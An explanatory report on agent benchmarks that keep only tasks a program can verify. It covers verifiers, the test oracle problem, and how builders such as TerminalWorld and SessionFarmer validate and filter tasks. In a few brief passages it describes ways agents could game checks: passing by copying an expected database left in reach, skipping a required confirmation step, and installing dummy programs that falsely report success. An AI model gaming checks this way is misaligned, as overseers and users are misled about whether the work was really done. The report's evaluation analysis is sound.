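# Agent benchmarks that keep only tasks a program can check: how the filtering is done, what it removes, and what the scores then mean

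## Tasks that a program can check, and why benchmark builders prefer them

A benchmark for AI systems is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. Developers use benchmarks to compare systems and track their progress. When language models only answered questions, scoring mostly meant comparing an answer with a key. An agent is a language model that acts in several steps by calling tools such as a command line, a web browser or an application's functions. Agents are harder to score because the result that matters is often a change they have made to something like a file, a booking or a customer's record.

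Many builders of agent benchmarks start from a large pool of work and keep only the tasks whose outcome a program can check. This makes scoring quick and repeatable, but it leaves out a good deal of work.

### A cancelled order and a kind apology

Suppose a shop wants to test a customer-service agent. A customer asks to cancel order 4417, a lamp ordered by mistake. The shop's database lists the order as pending, with a $60 card payment. The agent can look up orders, cancel them, change delivery addresses and issue refunds.

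A stretch of work like this one, with a starting state, a goal and an outcome, is called an episode. Builders may take episodes from records of real work or invent them, as in this example. To turn this one into a benchmark task, they put a copy of the database into a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that they can reset. This keeps the agent from cancelling anybody's real order and lets every attempt start from the same state. When the agent stops, a program called the verifier compares the database with the one the builders expect, in which order 4417 is cancelled, $60 is back on the same card, and all other records are unchanged. If the two match, the agent passes.

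The verifier in this example does not check what the agent told the customer. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains why with the example of a flight booking. The agent may finish by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Suppose instead that the lamp arrived broken, and the shop asks the agent to write the customer a kind apology. The sandbox works as well as before, and a program can open the letter, but there is no obvious standard to compare it with. A builder could require the word "sorry", the order number and a length under 150 words. A program can check these rules, but they don't measure kindness, since a curt letter can meet all three and a warm one that says "we let you down" instead of "sorry" fails.

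Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) wanted to measure how well models follow instructions, but found the standard behind a request such as "write with a funny tone" too unclear to score. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, they therefore built their benchmark, IFEval, from 25 types of instruction that a simple program can verify, such as a minimum number of words or a required keyword. *The Stability Trap* (2026) similarly separates objective instructions, which allow a strict true-or-false verdict, from subjective ones about tone or style, which "lack a universal ground truth".

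People can still judge an apology, and so can a judge model, which is a language model that grades work against written criteria. Anthropic's guide sketches a support task in which a program confirms the refund and a judge model decides whether the agent showed empathy. But an apology has no correct outcome that builders can write down in advance and a verifier can then test. In this report, a checkable task is one that has such an outcome.

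### Tests, final states and short answers

Programming benchmarks usually check an agent's work with software tests, small programs that run the code and compare its behaviour with what was intended. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss its faults. The agent receives the text of a real complaint or feature request, along with the code as it stood before a human programmer dealt with the issue, and must edit the code. The builders then run tests that they did not give the agent. At least one of these fails on the old code and passes once the human's fix is in place. That fix is the task's reference solution, a known correct answer also called the gold patch. Regression tests, a median of 51 per task, check that whatever worked before still works. The agent succeeds only if every test passes. Because the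 tests check behaviour, an agent can write quite different code from the human's and still pass.

A related method, fuzz testing, compares the output of the agent's code with that of a correct program on the same automatically generated inputs. These inputs must be chosen carefully. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that turns every negative number into zero. Testing it only on random negative inputs can't show whether it works.

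Where the work consists of changing records, builders compare final states, as in the invented shop. The real counterpart is τ-bench, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, which has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks and a language model playing the customer. In one retail task the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If only one of the two is possible, the customer prefers whatever saves more, and wants to hear both amounts. The verifier computes

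r = r_action × r_output,

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, which here means that the agent recorded the return of the bottle and changed nothing else. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Failing either condition gives a score of zero.

This only works if there is exactly one correct final database, which Yao and colleagues took care to ensure. If they had left out the customer's preferred payment method, the simulated customer might have named a different card on each run, and correct agents would have ended in different states. But Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Matter of TASTE* that many sequences of steps can be correct under such a check, as long as they reach the target state.

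Benchmarks for research tasks commonly check whether an agent's short answer matches the correct one. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes BrowseComp as a set of 1,266 questions designed to be hard to solve but to have short answers that are easy to verify. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean counterpart, explains that such questions must have a single answer that does not change over time. Zhu and colleagues warn that a verifier that looks for the right answer anywhere in the reply may still pass a reply that puts "not" in front of it or lists every possible answer.

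### Who supplies the expected answer

All of these verifiers compare an outcome with an expectation. Comparing the two is easy, but somebody first has to know what correct behaviour would be. Software engineers have long called this difficulty the test oracle problem. A test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour in a program. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978.

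*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses a leap-year function to show why a program's output can be hard to check. Given 1900, the function correctly returns "false", because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. A test can confirm this only if it has been given the rule. Anyone can look up the leap-year rule, but for most real programs nobody knows the right outputs in advance, and finding them by hand takes a lot of work.

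Testers can partly work around this. A crash is nearly always a fault, whatever the program is for, and two programs that should agree can be checked against each other. These methods catch some errors without a full description of correct behaviour, but they can't establish that an agent cancelled the right order. Barr and colleagues write that when nothing else is available, the expected behaviour has to come from a person who knows the informal norms of the field.

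Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would point to in defending an oracle's verdict. For SWE-bench, it is the tests that came with the human programmer's fix. For τ-bench, it is a goal state that annotators wrote based on the shop's written policy, and for BrowseComp, it is an answer that the question's writer supplied. In each case, people decided what counts as correct before the agent began, and the program applies their decision. Yao and colleagues describe this as accepting slow, careful annotation in exchange for fast evaluation. These human decisions can also need correcting. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) recounts that software engineers removed tasks with vague descriptions or overly strict tests when building SWE-bench Verified, a later selection from SWE-bench.

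The apology is hard to check with a program because the check must be written before the letter. A reader can tell whether a particular letter is kind after reading it, but nobody can write a description beforehand that covers every kind letter and excludes the rest, at least not in terms a program could apply.

### The builders' case

Benchmark builders have good reasons to insist on a check that gives a definite result. Bercovich (2026) explains them in *Good Benchmarks*, drawing on experience with Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Bercovich requires every task to be verifiable, well-specified, solvable, difficult, realistic, outcome-verified and robust.

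A task counts as verifiable here only if its checking program is "all-but-guaranteed to detect errors and all-but-guaranteed to accept correct ...". Running the program hundreds of times should also turn up no failures of its own, such as a crash or a time limit that is too short. Bercovich tells reviewers to reject any task with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun". If a task is well specified, two experts who each wrote a verifier from its description would accept the same work. The apology task fails this test badly, because the two experts would probably not even start from the same list of features.

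A task graded on its outcome leaves the agent free to choose its method. It may not require a particular text editor when another would do, and Bercovich allows constraints on the process only to prevent cheating. A robust task behaves the same next year and on another machine, so it cannot depend on live external services or on software packages whose versions may change.

The list also includes realism, meaning there should be a situation in which someone is paid to do the task. Plenty of paid work, including the apology, has no verifier, and Bercovich's rule is to reject it. Realism therefore counts only among tasks that a program can check. The need for a verifier also affects how builders word the tasks they keep. When an instruction allows several reasonable approaches, the builder must either write a verifier that accepts them all or tighten the instruction, and Bercovich considers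 tightening simpler "because verifiers are the hard part".

Other builders stress cost and repeatability. Anthropic describes programs as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible graders, but brittle when valid work departs from the expected pattern. It calls human graders the gold standard, but slow and expensive. These differences matter most when builders want repeated trials. Yao and colleagues measured how often an agent succeeds at the same task several times in a row. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but had about a 25% chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task. Eight attempts at each of 115 tasks produce 920 conversations per model, which a program can grade quickly but would take a panel of reviewers weeks.

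A program also adds no judgment of its own when it grades. Yao and colleagues present the database comparison as a replacement for "subjective and noisy human judgments", and two laboratories that run the same verifier on the same final state should get the same result. Somebody still used judgment to choose the expected state, but that choice is the same for every agent, and others can inspect it if the builders publish the task.

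Tasks that a program can check are useful for training models as well as testing them. In reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, the checking program can supply the reward. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This "law" is a rule of thumb, not a measured relation, but it helps explain why checkable tasks attract so much effort.

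### Errors, validity and coverage

A verifier can pass work that does not fulfil the task (a false acceptance) or fail work that does (a false rejection). Yao and colleagues concede that τ-bench allows some false acceptances. The shop's policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before a return, but an agent that skips this step can still leave the database in the expected state. Anthropic reports a false rejection from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy. Its solution was better for the customer, but it failed the task as written.

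Barr and colleagues formalise this distinction. Let D(a) mean that the oracle accepts behaviour a, and G(a) that the behaviour is correct. An oracle is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning it never accepts incorrect behaviour, and complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning it never rejects correct behaviour. In general an oracle cannot be both. To meet Bercovich's two near-guarantees, builders need an oracle that is nearly sound and nearly complete.

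Reducing one kind of error often increases the other, as IFEval shows. One of its instructions is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model bolds the sentence with asterisks, an exact match fails. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score, which also accepts a response that passes after the program removes such formatting, or the first or last line. GPT-4 followed all the instructions in 76.9% of prompts on the strict score and 79.3% on the loose one. But removing a line can bring an overlong response under its word limit, so some of the gain may be false acceptance.

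In their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, Zhu and colleagues introduce the terms "task validity" and "outcome validity" for two conditions that a score has to meet. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the builders want to test. A capable agent fails if the cancel function in the shop's sandbox is broken, and an incapable one may pass by copying the expected database if it sits in a folder that the agent can open. Outcome validity holds when the verifier's verdict correctly indicates whether the agent did the task. A verifier that checks the order's status but ignores the refund lacks outcome validity.

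A benchmark's coverage is how much of the work of interest its tasks represent. Keren and colleagues use the word more narrowly. They measure coverage by the variety of tool sequences in the correct solutions, which shows whether a benchmark keeps repeating the same few procedures. By that measure, a customer-service benchmark could do very well even if none of its tasks called for an apology. Their definition of a valid task also requires that it can be verified automatically, so a task that called for an apology would count as invalid because a program couldn't check it.

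A score on checkable tasks therefore raises two separate questions. The first is whether the verifier correctly grades the tasks that the builders kept. People can investigate this by examining the tasks, grading the same work again by other means, or asking those who do such work for a living. The second is whether the kept tasks represent the ones the builders dropped, which a better verifier does not help answer. For example, a flawless check on cancellations would give the shop no evidence about how its agent apologises.

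## How builders test whether an episode can be checked

Builders often struggle to tell from reading an episode whether a program could check it. Most work is harder to check than the cancelled order but easier than the kind apology, and a verifier that looks sensible may accept an empty folder or reject a good answer. Many builders therefore turn the episode into a draft task and run the verifier on attempts whose correct verdict they already know. If the verifier gives wrong verdicts and they can't fix it, they drop the episode.

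*TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such procedure in detail. The researchers started with 80,870 recordings from asciinema, a website where programmers share command-line sessions, and ended up with 1,530 tasks. A recording contains the commands someone typed and the computer's responses, all as text. It often doesn't state the person's goal, and it doesn't include the machine they were using or a test of success. Chu and colleagues use language models to reconstruct these missing parts, then run trials to see whether the result works as a task.

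### From a recording to a draft task

Suppose the secretary of a chess club has three sign-up lists. The file spring.txt contains Cy and Ann, summer.txt contains Bo and Ann, and autumn.txt contains Cy and Dee. In a recorded session, the secretary mistypes a command, looks through the files, and then prints one combined list without duplicates.

Chu and colleagues first discard clearly unsuitable recordings, such as those that show passwords, use full-screen text editors or need Windows. The secretary's recording passes this step, so a language model reads it and writes an instruction for the agent. The instruction must describe the final state without naming commands or listing steps, because those would give away the solution. It must also name the output file and its format, so that the tests can be written to check the right file. For the secretary's recording, the instruction might be: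 "Write every name on the three lists to /app/result.txt, one per line, without duplicates."

A language model also extracts a reference solution from the recording as a script, leaving out typos and failed attempts. The tests will examine files, so the script must save its result to a file even if the person only printed it on the screen. The secretary's script joins the three lists and passes them to a command that sorts the lines and removes duplicates. The result is Ann, Bo, Cy, Dee. The names are in alphabetical order only because the command sorts them, and the instruction doesn't ask for that order.

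Next, an agent works out which software the script needs, rebuilds that environment in a sandbox and runs the script there. If the script stops with an error, the agent reads the message, repairs the sandbox and tries again until the script finishes without reporting an error. Chu and colleagues forbid the agent to install fake programs, because it could otherwise replace a missing database program with a dummy that does nothing and reports success.

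The agent then writes the tests. It records the state of the sandbox before and after the reference solution runs, and the difference shows what a successful attempt should change. For the secretary's task, the difference is one new file with four lines. The agent might test whether the file exists, or whether its contents match those of the reference file. Chu and colleagues tell it to avoid testing details that vary from run to run, such as timestamps.

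The expected answer thus comes from a language model's reconstruction of the recorded person's work. If the script contains a mistake that causes no error message, an agent may have to repeat the mistake to pass the tests.

### The three trials

The draft task now goes through three kinds of trial, each in a fresh copy of the sandbox. Let V(x) be the verdict after script x has run, r the reference solution, ∅ a run in which nothing happens, and p an incomplete version of r. Chu and colleagues admit the task only if

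V(r) = pass, V(∅) = fail, and V(p) = fail for every p they try.

Every test must pass when the reference solution runs. This catches the most extreme false rejections, where a test is so strict that even the reference solution fails it. It also shows that the task has a solution.

Every test must fail in the null run. This keeps the tests from accepting an untouched sandbox, which could happen if the agent that built the sandbox left a copy of result.txt in it. The rule also restricts what builders can test. A test that the three original lists are still intact would pass in a null run, so it would have to be part of a test on the new file. SWE-bench's regression tests would also break the rule, because they already pass on the old code.

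In the partial trials, the agent removes commands from the reference solution, and at least one test must then fail. This helps catch tests that would accept half-finished work.

If a trial gives the wrong verdict, the agent corrects the tests and repeats the trials. If necessary, it also updates the instruction to state what the tests check. About 11% of the tasks that eventually passed needed more than one round. If the repair budget runs out before a task passes, the task is discarded.

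The table below shows the verdicts that three possible tests for the secretary's task would give. The last row shows a correct attempt by an agent that kept the names in the order they first appear. This attempt was not one of the trials.

| Attempt | Contents of result.txt | Does the file exist? | Is it identical to the reference solution's file? | Does it hold the right names, once each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
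| Reference solution | Ann, Bo, Cy, Dee | pass | pass | pass |
| Null run | no file | fail | fail | fail |
| Partial solution that only joins the lists | Cy, Ann, Bo, Ann, Cy, Dee | pass | fail | fail |
| Correct alternative | Cy, Ann, Bo, Dee | pass | fail | pass |

The existence test accepts the partial solution, so the agent has to repair the test. The exact-match test and the names test give the same results in all three trials, and either could end up in the benchmark. But the exact-match test rejects a correct answer because it isn't in alphabetical order.

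Partial trials can make a test too strict. Suppose the secretary's script had created a temporary file and deleted it at the end. If the agent removes only this last command, the shortened script still writes the correct list, but the trial requires some test to fail. The agent could meet this requirement by testing whether the temporary file is gone and adding the deletion to the instruction. The task would then be fair, but it would include a step that the secretary may never have cared about. Chu and colleagues make this less likely by stripping redundant commands from the recording beforehand.

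### Finding the episode in a coding conversation

A terminal recording usually covers one piece of work, but a conversation between a programmer and a coding agent may cover several, or only part of one. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes SessionFarmer, a system that turns such conversations into benchmark tasks. Its source records link each conversation, or session, to the code versions the programmer saved while it was open. These links can be misleading because the programmer may have had a second session open to ask about something else.

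SessionFarmer first groups successive versions that are at most 24 hours apart and share a session. A language model then reads each session alongside the changes to the code and judges whether it contributed to them, citing specific messages or edits. The session counts only if three separate judgments are all positive. Next, the model divides the remaining versions into episodes with one goal each. It does this twice, independently, and SessionFarmer keeps an episode only if both runs produce the same start and end. This removes boundaries that depend on chance, though the model could still make the same mistake twice.

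In one project, four versions saved within 20 hours were first grouped together. They covered documentation, a filter for web notifications, the packaging of a worker program, and scheduled tasks. Only the packaging and the scheduled tasks became episodes, and these were kept separate. The filter change fell below SessionFarmer's minimum of 100 changed lines of code.

The agent under test gets no messages after the task description, so the description has to contain everything the programmer asked for during the session. In 87.6% of the tasks, the description draws on something the programmer said after the opening message. SessionFarmer writes the description as a list of separate requirements, links each to the messages that support it, and leaves out any that the programmer later withdrew.

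The sandbox has to work without internet access, so SessionFarmer checks that fresh copies of both the old code and the finished code run in it with the network switched off. It also runs one test that should pass and one that should fail, to confirm that the testing program reports the difference rather than always reporting success.

### Variants that each break one requirement

Partial solutions only roughly imitate wrong work, since a complete program can still fail in one unusual case. SessionFarmer creates up to five variants of the finished code, each breaking exactly one requirement, and the tests must reject them all. The finished code must also pass the tests in three fresh runs, which helps expose tests whose results change by chance. At least one test of the requested changes must fail on the old code. Unlike TerminalWorld's null run, this rule allows tests that check whether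 existing features still work.

One task involved a list of internet addresses allowed to use a server. If the list was empty, the server should admit everyone; otherwise, it should admit only the addresses the list covered. The code therefore had to check that the list contained no individual addresses *and* no address ranges before admitting everyone. One variant changed this "and" to "or", so the server admitted everyone when the list contained only ranges. The first version of the tests missed the error because it used only lists with both individual addresses and ranges. The second version caught it by testing an address outside the range against a list with only a range.

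The first usable versions of the tests often had gaps like this, missing 271 of 1,307 variants (20.7%). The agent that writes the tests never sees the variants' code. If a variant passes the tests, the agent learns only which requirement the variant breaks, under what condition, and what goes wrong. The agent therefore has to test the behaviour, because it can't look for the altered line.

For the secretary's task, one variant might ignore the autumn list, another keep the duplicates, and another separate the names with commas. The exact-match test rejects all three because it accepts only the reference solution's exact output. Variants can therefore show that a test is too lenient, but not that it is too strict.

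### A solver that has not seen the answer

To find tests that are too strict, builders need correct work that differs from the reference solution. SessionFarmer gets it from a blind solver, an agent that attempts the task with only the description, the old code and the sandbox. The agent that wrote the tests then reads the attempt and judges whether it meets the requirements. If its judgment differs from the test result, the agent must revise the tests until the two agree. The reference solution must still pass the revised tests, and the old code and the variants must still fail them.

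Suppose the secretary's blind solver writes a short program that keeps the names in their original order. The exact-match test rejects the result, but the instruction doesn't mention order, so the test writer replaces that test with the names test. Lu and colleagues describe a similar problem in real code, where tests look for the name of an internal function found only in the reference solution.

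This guards against false rejection better than running the reference solution does, but the protection is still small. Each task gets one blind attempt, which exposes an over-strict test only if the attempt is correct and the test rejects it. If the test writer judges the attempt correctly, the chance of finding the fault is the probability that the solver's work is correct times the share of its correct solutions that the test would reject. For a solver that succeeds half the time and a test that rejects 30% of its correct solutions, that chance is 15%. The check helps least on hard tasks, where the solver seldom succeeds.

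The agent that wrote the tests also decides whether they are wrong, so its judgment is not independent either. It runs on the same model as the blind solver, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two may share habits. If the solver also uses the command that sorts the names, the exact-match test stays in place. Lu and colleagues found that the revisions reduced false rejections but increased false acceptances.

Blind attempts, the reviews and the resulting revisions used 42% of the tokens (the units of text that language models read and write) that Lu and colleagues recorded while building their public benchmark. Each finished task took an average of about 106 minutes of machine time, including the time spent on discarded candidates. Lu and colleagues compare this with FrontierCode, a benchmark written by people, which took over 40 hours of human work per task.

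### Runs by an agent that has the answer

When builders invent an episode, they may have no recorded solution to replay. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that must act on images by calling tools, for instance by reading a photograph and updating a calendar. A language model invents each scenario and writes out the records that should exist at the start and at the end. At that point, nobody has shown that the available tools can turn the starting records into the final ones.

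To test whether an episode can be checked, Ma and colleagues run what they call an oracle agent. It attempts the task itself, rather than judging results as a test oracle does, and is given the expected changes to the records, the criteria for completion and a list of the expected tools. They used a strong model, Claude 4.5 Opus, so that a failure would be more likely to come from the scenario than from the agent.

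A scenario passes if the oracle agent's changes match the expected ones with a score of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match, and a judge model also approves its work. The score gives partial credit for similar text, so a good scenario can pass despite differences in wording. The score can also stay high despite a misread name or a wrong field, so the judge model's approval is a useful second condition.

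A blind solver's success suggests that the description contains enough information, because the solver has little else to go on. An oracle agent can't replace a blind solver because it already has the expected result, so it may succeed even if the description omits something or the photograph is illegible.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the run can't detect a scenario that is solvable but doesn't match what the user wants. Three people therefore reviewed 100 scenarios each. They looked at the images, the oracle agent's steps and the resulting records, and checked that successful runs didn't pass by accident. When a run failed, they decided whether the scenario was faulty or the mismatch was minor. They repaired some scenarios, most often by adding a missing record to the starting state, and removed others.

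### Replaying a planned sequence of tool calls

*AgentSkiller* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler replays, mainly to produce training data for agents. The system plans a sequence of tool calls, such as logging in, finding an order and cancelling it, and fills in records from a simulated database. It then runs the sequence and keeps it only if it finishes without errors. This catches plans that fail with particular records. For example, a service may refuse to cancel an order that has already shipped. The system sorts failures into violations of the service's policy, invalid data and bugs in the simulated service.

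Some tasks involve two services, such as a hospital and an insurer, and few existing records satisfy the rules of both. The system creates suitable records for these tasks, runs the sequence, and restores the database if the run fails.

Sun and colleagues describe the result as "100% executable and bug-free". The replay supports the claim of executability, but it can't rule out bugs, because a service can make a mistake without reporting an error. If a refund function returned $6 instead of $60, the replay would still succeed, and the wrong amount would become part of the expected state. The system tests the services beforehand, but a language model writes those tests as well.

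When Sun and colleagues later grade an agent, they compare changes to the database. Let Δ_gold be the changes that the planned sequence makes and Δ_agent those that the agent makes. The condition is

Δ_gold ⊆ Δ_agent,

which means that the agent must make every planned change but may make others. This is more lenient than τ-bench's exact comparison. Taken alone, it would accept an agent that cancelled the right order and then a second one by mistake. A separate check on the tool calls is meant to allow extra steps only if they do no harm.

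### Removing episodes before asking a question

Sometimes builders can rule out an episode without running anything. *FactoryBench* (2026) tests models on questions about sensor recordings from industrial robots. The models don't call tools, but the builders still have to establish a correct answer to each question. They generate the questions from 21 templates and compute most of the answers from the recordings and their labels.

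Before drawing any questions, builders remove the episodes that lack the data the question template needs. A question about the cause of a fault needs an episode with the cause labeled. A question about a future sensor reading needs a recording that continues past the part the model sees, far enough to include the true value.

Even when the label is correct, it may be impossible to work out the answer from the extract. A collision can last only tens of milliseconds, so a one-second extract chosen at random could miss it and still be labeled as a collision. For faults like this, the builders require the extract to include the moment of the fault.

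They also looked for questions that are too easy to guess. In an early sample of 400 questions, they replaced the sensor readings with random fluctuations and tested four models again. Scores on the simplest questions stayed about the same or rose slightly, which suggests that the models could answer many of them from the wording, the options and the remaining labels. Much like a null run, this check tests whether a model can do well without the evidence.

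### One correct solution and all the others

Builders want to know that a verifier accepts every correct attempt and rejects every incorrect one. Null runs, partial solutions and variants give them several samples of incorrect work, but the reference solution is their only sample of correct work. It is also unrepresentative, because the agent wrote the tests by looking at what this solution does, so the tests are most likely to accept it.

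Chu and colleagues nonetheless credit the reference trial with preventing false rejections. To show that their tests accept alternatives, they compared the commands in agents' successful attempts with those in the reference solutions. In the median case, 21.4% of the distinct commands used in either appeared in both. In one task, the reference solution used the program ettercap to extract login details from recorded network traffic, while agents passed using another program and Python code.

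This shows that the tests often accept a different method. But the comparison includes only attempts that passed, so it can't show how many correct attempts the tests rejected. Different methods can also produce identical files. An agent might sort the secretary's lists with its own program, share no commands with the reference solution, and still pass the exact-match test.

Chu and colleagues also examined failed attempts and report that in 66.4% of them, the agent took a reasonable approach but got a meaningful detail of the final state wrong. In one case, it mistook the name of a build target for a file name. This is good evidence that the tests catch near misses, but it doesn't measure how often they reject correct work.

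The trials also cannot show that a task still matches the original episode. If a language model misreads the goal, it may produce an instruction, a script and tests that agree with each other and pass every trial. Three members of the TerminalWorld team compared 150 finished tasks with the original recordings and judged, by majority vote, that 14 no longer matched what the person intended. In some of these, the main goal was missing and only a secondary step remained.

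Human reviewers can catch some of these faults. For a smaller set of 200 tasks, four members of the team ran each reference solution step by step and checked that the instruction stated everything the tests required. A reviewer checking the secretary's task this way would have good reason to reject the exact-match test, because the instruction never mentions alphabetical order.

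## Which episodes are dropped, according to construction records

Some benchmark builders publish how many candidates remained after each stage of filtering and why they dropped the others. The overall retention rate, or the share of candidates that pass every stage, ranges from about 2% to 77%, largely because builders start counting at different points. The reasons are more informative than the rates because they show that a program could have checked much of the dropped work.

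### From 80,870 recordings to 1,530 tasks

Chu and colleagues kept fewer than one in fifty of the terminal recordings they collected for TerminalWorld.

| Stage | Before | After | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening the recordings | 80,870 | 9,492 | 11.7% |
| Rebuilding the environment | 9,492 | 5,035 | 53.0% |
| Writing and trying out the tests | 5,035 | 1,530 | 30.4% |
| Whole procedure | 80,870 | 1,530 | 1.9% |

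Screening accounts for nine-tenths of the losses. About 37% of all recordings had fewer than three commands, lasted only seconds, or contained private or unsafe material. Another 27% involved graphical programs or full-screen ones such as text editors. A language model rejected a further 8% as aimless exploration, and under 1% relied on outside resources that no longer existed. These reasons cover at most 73% of the recordings, but screening removed 88%, so roughly 12,000 of the losses have no published breakdown. Some of these may have needed Windows or proprietary software.

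The next stage dropped 4,457 recordings because the agent couldn't rebuild the environment. In over 90% of these failures, the agent reached its limit on steps or spending, or the software that runs it crashed. Network errors and files that were no longer available accounted for under 2%.

Another 3,505 tasks failed while the agent was writing and trying out the tests. About 61% of them, or roughly 2,100, were infeasible, meaning unsolvable or unverifiable, and about 37% hit a cost limit. The infeasible tasks were under 3% of everything dropped. Budget limits and software errors removed over 5,000.

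Most recordings never reached a trial, so the 3% does not estimate how much terminal work is uncheckable. Chu and colleagues' main results come from the smaller set of 200 tasks, or about one recording in 400. This set was deliberately chosen to favour complex tasks, and its reference solutions contain about 23% more commands on average.

### From coding conversations to 242 tasks

Lu and colleagues give more detailed counts for SessionFarmer, but they count conversations at first, then groups of code versions, then episodes, so a single retention rate for the whole procedure would be misleading.

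Of the initial 5,851 conversations, 2,046 were removed before any model read them. Among those removed, 964 came from projects without a suitable licence, 919 were not in the format of the coding agent Claude Code, and 156 came from projects that were no longer online. None of these removals depended on whether a program could check the work.

The code versions linked to the remaining conversations formed 2,708 clusters. In 1,393 of them, Lu and colleagues could not confirm that any conversation had contributed to the code. They regrouped the rest into 1,367 smaller clusters and searched these for episodes with a single goal. They found no suitable episode in 863. In another 91, the model's two runs set different boundaries for the episode, and 74 ran into technical failures or limits. The other 339 clusters yielded 356 episodes. Lu and colleagues then removed duplicates and episodes with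 too many conversations or an unsuitable amount of code, leaving 338.

Of these 338 episodes, 242 (71.6%) became finished tasks. The table shows what happened to the other 96.

| Reason for dropping the episode | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The finished code failed a quality review | 34 |
| The task description failed its review three times | 27 |
| The finished code conflicted with the task description | 18 |
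| No set of tests passed all the checks | 12 |
| The process hit a budget or delivery limit | 3 |
| The agent could not build the environment | 1 |
| The source record was incomplete | 1 |

Only 12 of the 338 episodes failed because the agent couldn't write tests that passed every check. But all 338 had already come through a search that favours checkable work. Lu and colleagues exclude documentation-only changes, changes with no observable effect on the program's behaviour, and work that needs outside credentials or special hardware. The model that proposes an episode must also supply a plan for checking it. The 863 clusters with no suitable episode may therefore include much work that no program could check.

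The largest loss in the table, 34 of the 309 tasks that reached this stage, comes from a review of code quality and has little to do with whether a program can check the task. A judge model rates the finished code for clarity, design and fit with the rest of the project, and Lu and colleagues drop the task if the code falls short. Agents under test later have to meet the same standard. Some of the dropped tasks may have had overly harsh criteria, but others probably came from ordinary work that programmers saved even though it was badly written. Leaving out such work makes programming look somewhat tidier than it is.

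### Which reasons mean that a program could not check the work

Trivial recordings are often the easiest to check. For example, a program can confirm that a folder was created, but a task that simple would be a poor test of an agent. Recordings with private material can be just as easy to check, but builders have good reason not to publish them.

Many of the recordings with full-screen programs also have a checkable result. For example, changing a settings file in a text editor leaves a saved file that a verifier could compare with the expected one. Chu and colleagues exclude these recordings because their benchmark covers only work done by typing commands. They leave full-screen programs to future research.

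A task that needs outside credentials or live services is hard to repeat elsewhere, but someone with the right access may be able to check it. *SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents work better with one long file of instructions or with a short file that points to supporting ones. It left out six of 88 eligible tasks and named each of them. One is to turn an essay into an audiobook, and its verifier needs an account with a speech-recognition service. Another needs paid access to powerful processors to train a model.

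The other four were dropped because the single-file version of their instructions exceeded 100,000 tokens, and Chen and colleagues worried that such tasks would dominate their cost estimates. One of the four asks for a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so it is among the easiest kinds of task for a program to verify. The size limit could affect the study's result, because splitting up instructions might help most when they are very long.

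Failures at the testing stage come closest in these records to showing that work can't be checked, but they also include badly drafted tasks. If the language model had misread the chess club recording and written an instruction that mentioned a fourth sign-up list that didn't exist, the task would be unsolvable, even though the secretary's real work would be just as easy to check. Chu and colleagues' figure of 61% combines unsolvable and unverifiable tasks, so it doesn't show how much of the work had no testable outcome.

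When an agent runs out of budget, it may have needed only one more attempt, or the work may have had no stable outcome to test.

Builders would probably pass over an episode like the kind apology while looking for suitable material, so it would never be counted as a verifier failure. The counts at the testing stage therefore understate how much uncheckable work the whole procedure leaves out.

### Repairing a draft instead of discarding it

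The number of drafts that fail depends partly on how hard builders try to fix them. *FACET* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that invents terminal tasks for training agents. It combines skills, which are packages of instructions like those in SkillJuror, into scenarios that each require several of them. A judge model had already approved the 7,852 starting scenarios as suitable for terminal tasks, which is one reason FACET's overall retention rate, 77%, is so much higher than TerminalWorld's.

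The environment built successfully at the first attempt for 6,630 scenarios, and repairs saved another 874. The researchers then removed 58 drafts with problems such as weak tests or unclear deliverables, which left 7,446 for validation. A valid draft had to pass the null run and the reference trial, as TerminalWorld's tasks do.

Only 2,856 drafts (38.4%) met these conditions at first. For each of the others, the system used the error to work out whether the instruction, the environment, the solution or the verifier was at fault. It repaired only that part and tried again from a clean sandbox, up to five times. This recovered 3,222 drafts and raised the total to 6,078 (81.6%). Discarding every draft that failed at first would have removed 4,590 drafts, 70% of which were repairable.

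In a smaller experiment, Shi and colleagues used the same 100 scenarios to compare three ways of writing a task. When the system wrote the solution before the verifier, 46 of the 99 drafts that reached validation were valid at first, compared with 22 of 91 when it wrote the verifier first and 36 of 96 when it wrote everything at once. Of the 88 scenarios that reached validation under all three methods, 29 succeeded only when the solution was written before the verifier, and 9 succeeded only in the reverse order. Because the scenarios were the same, the difference in initial validity must come from how the system turned them into tasks.

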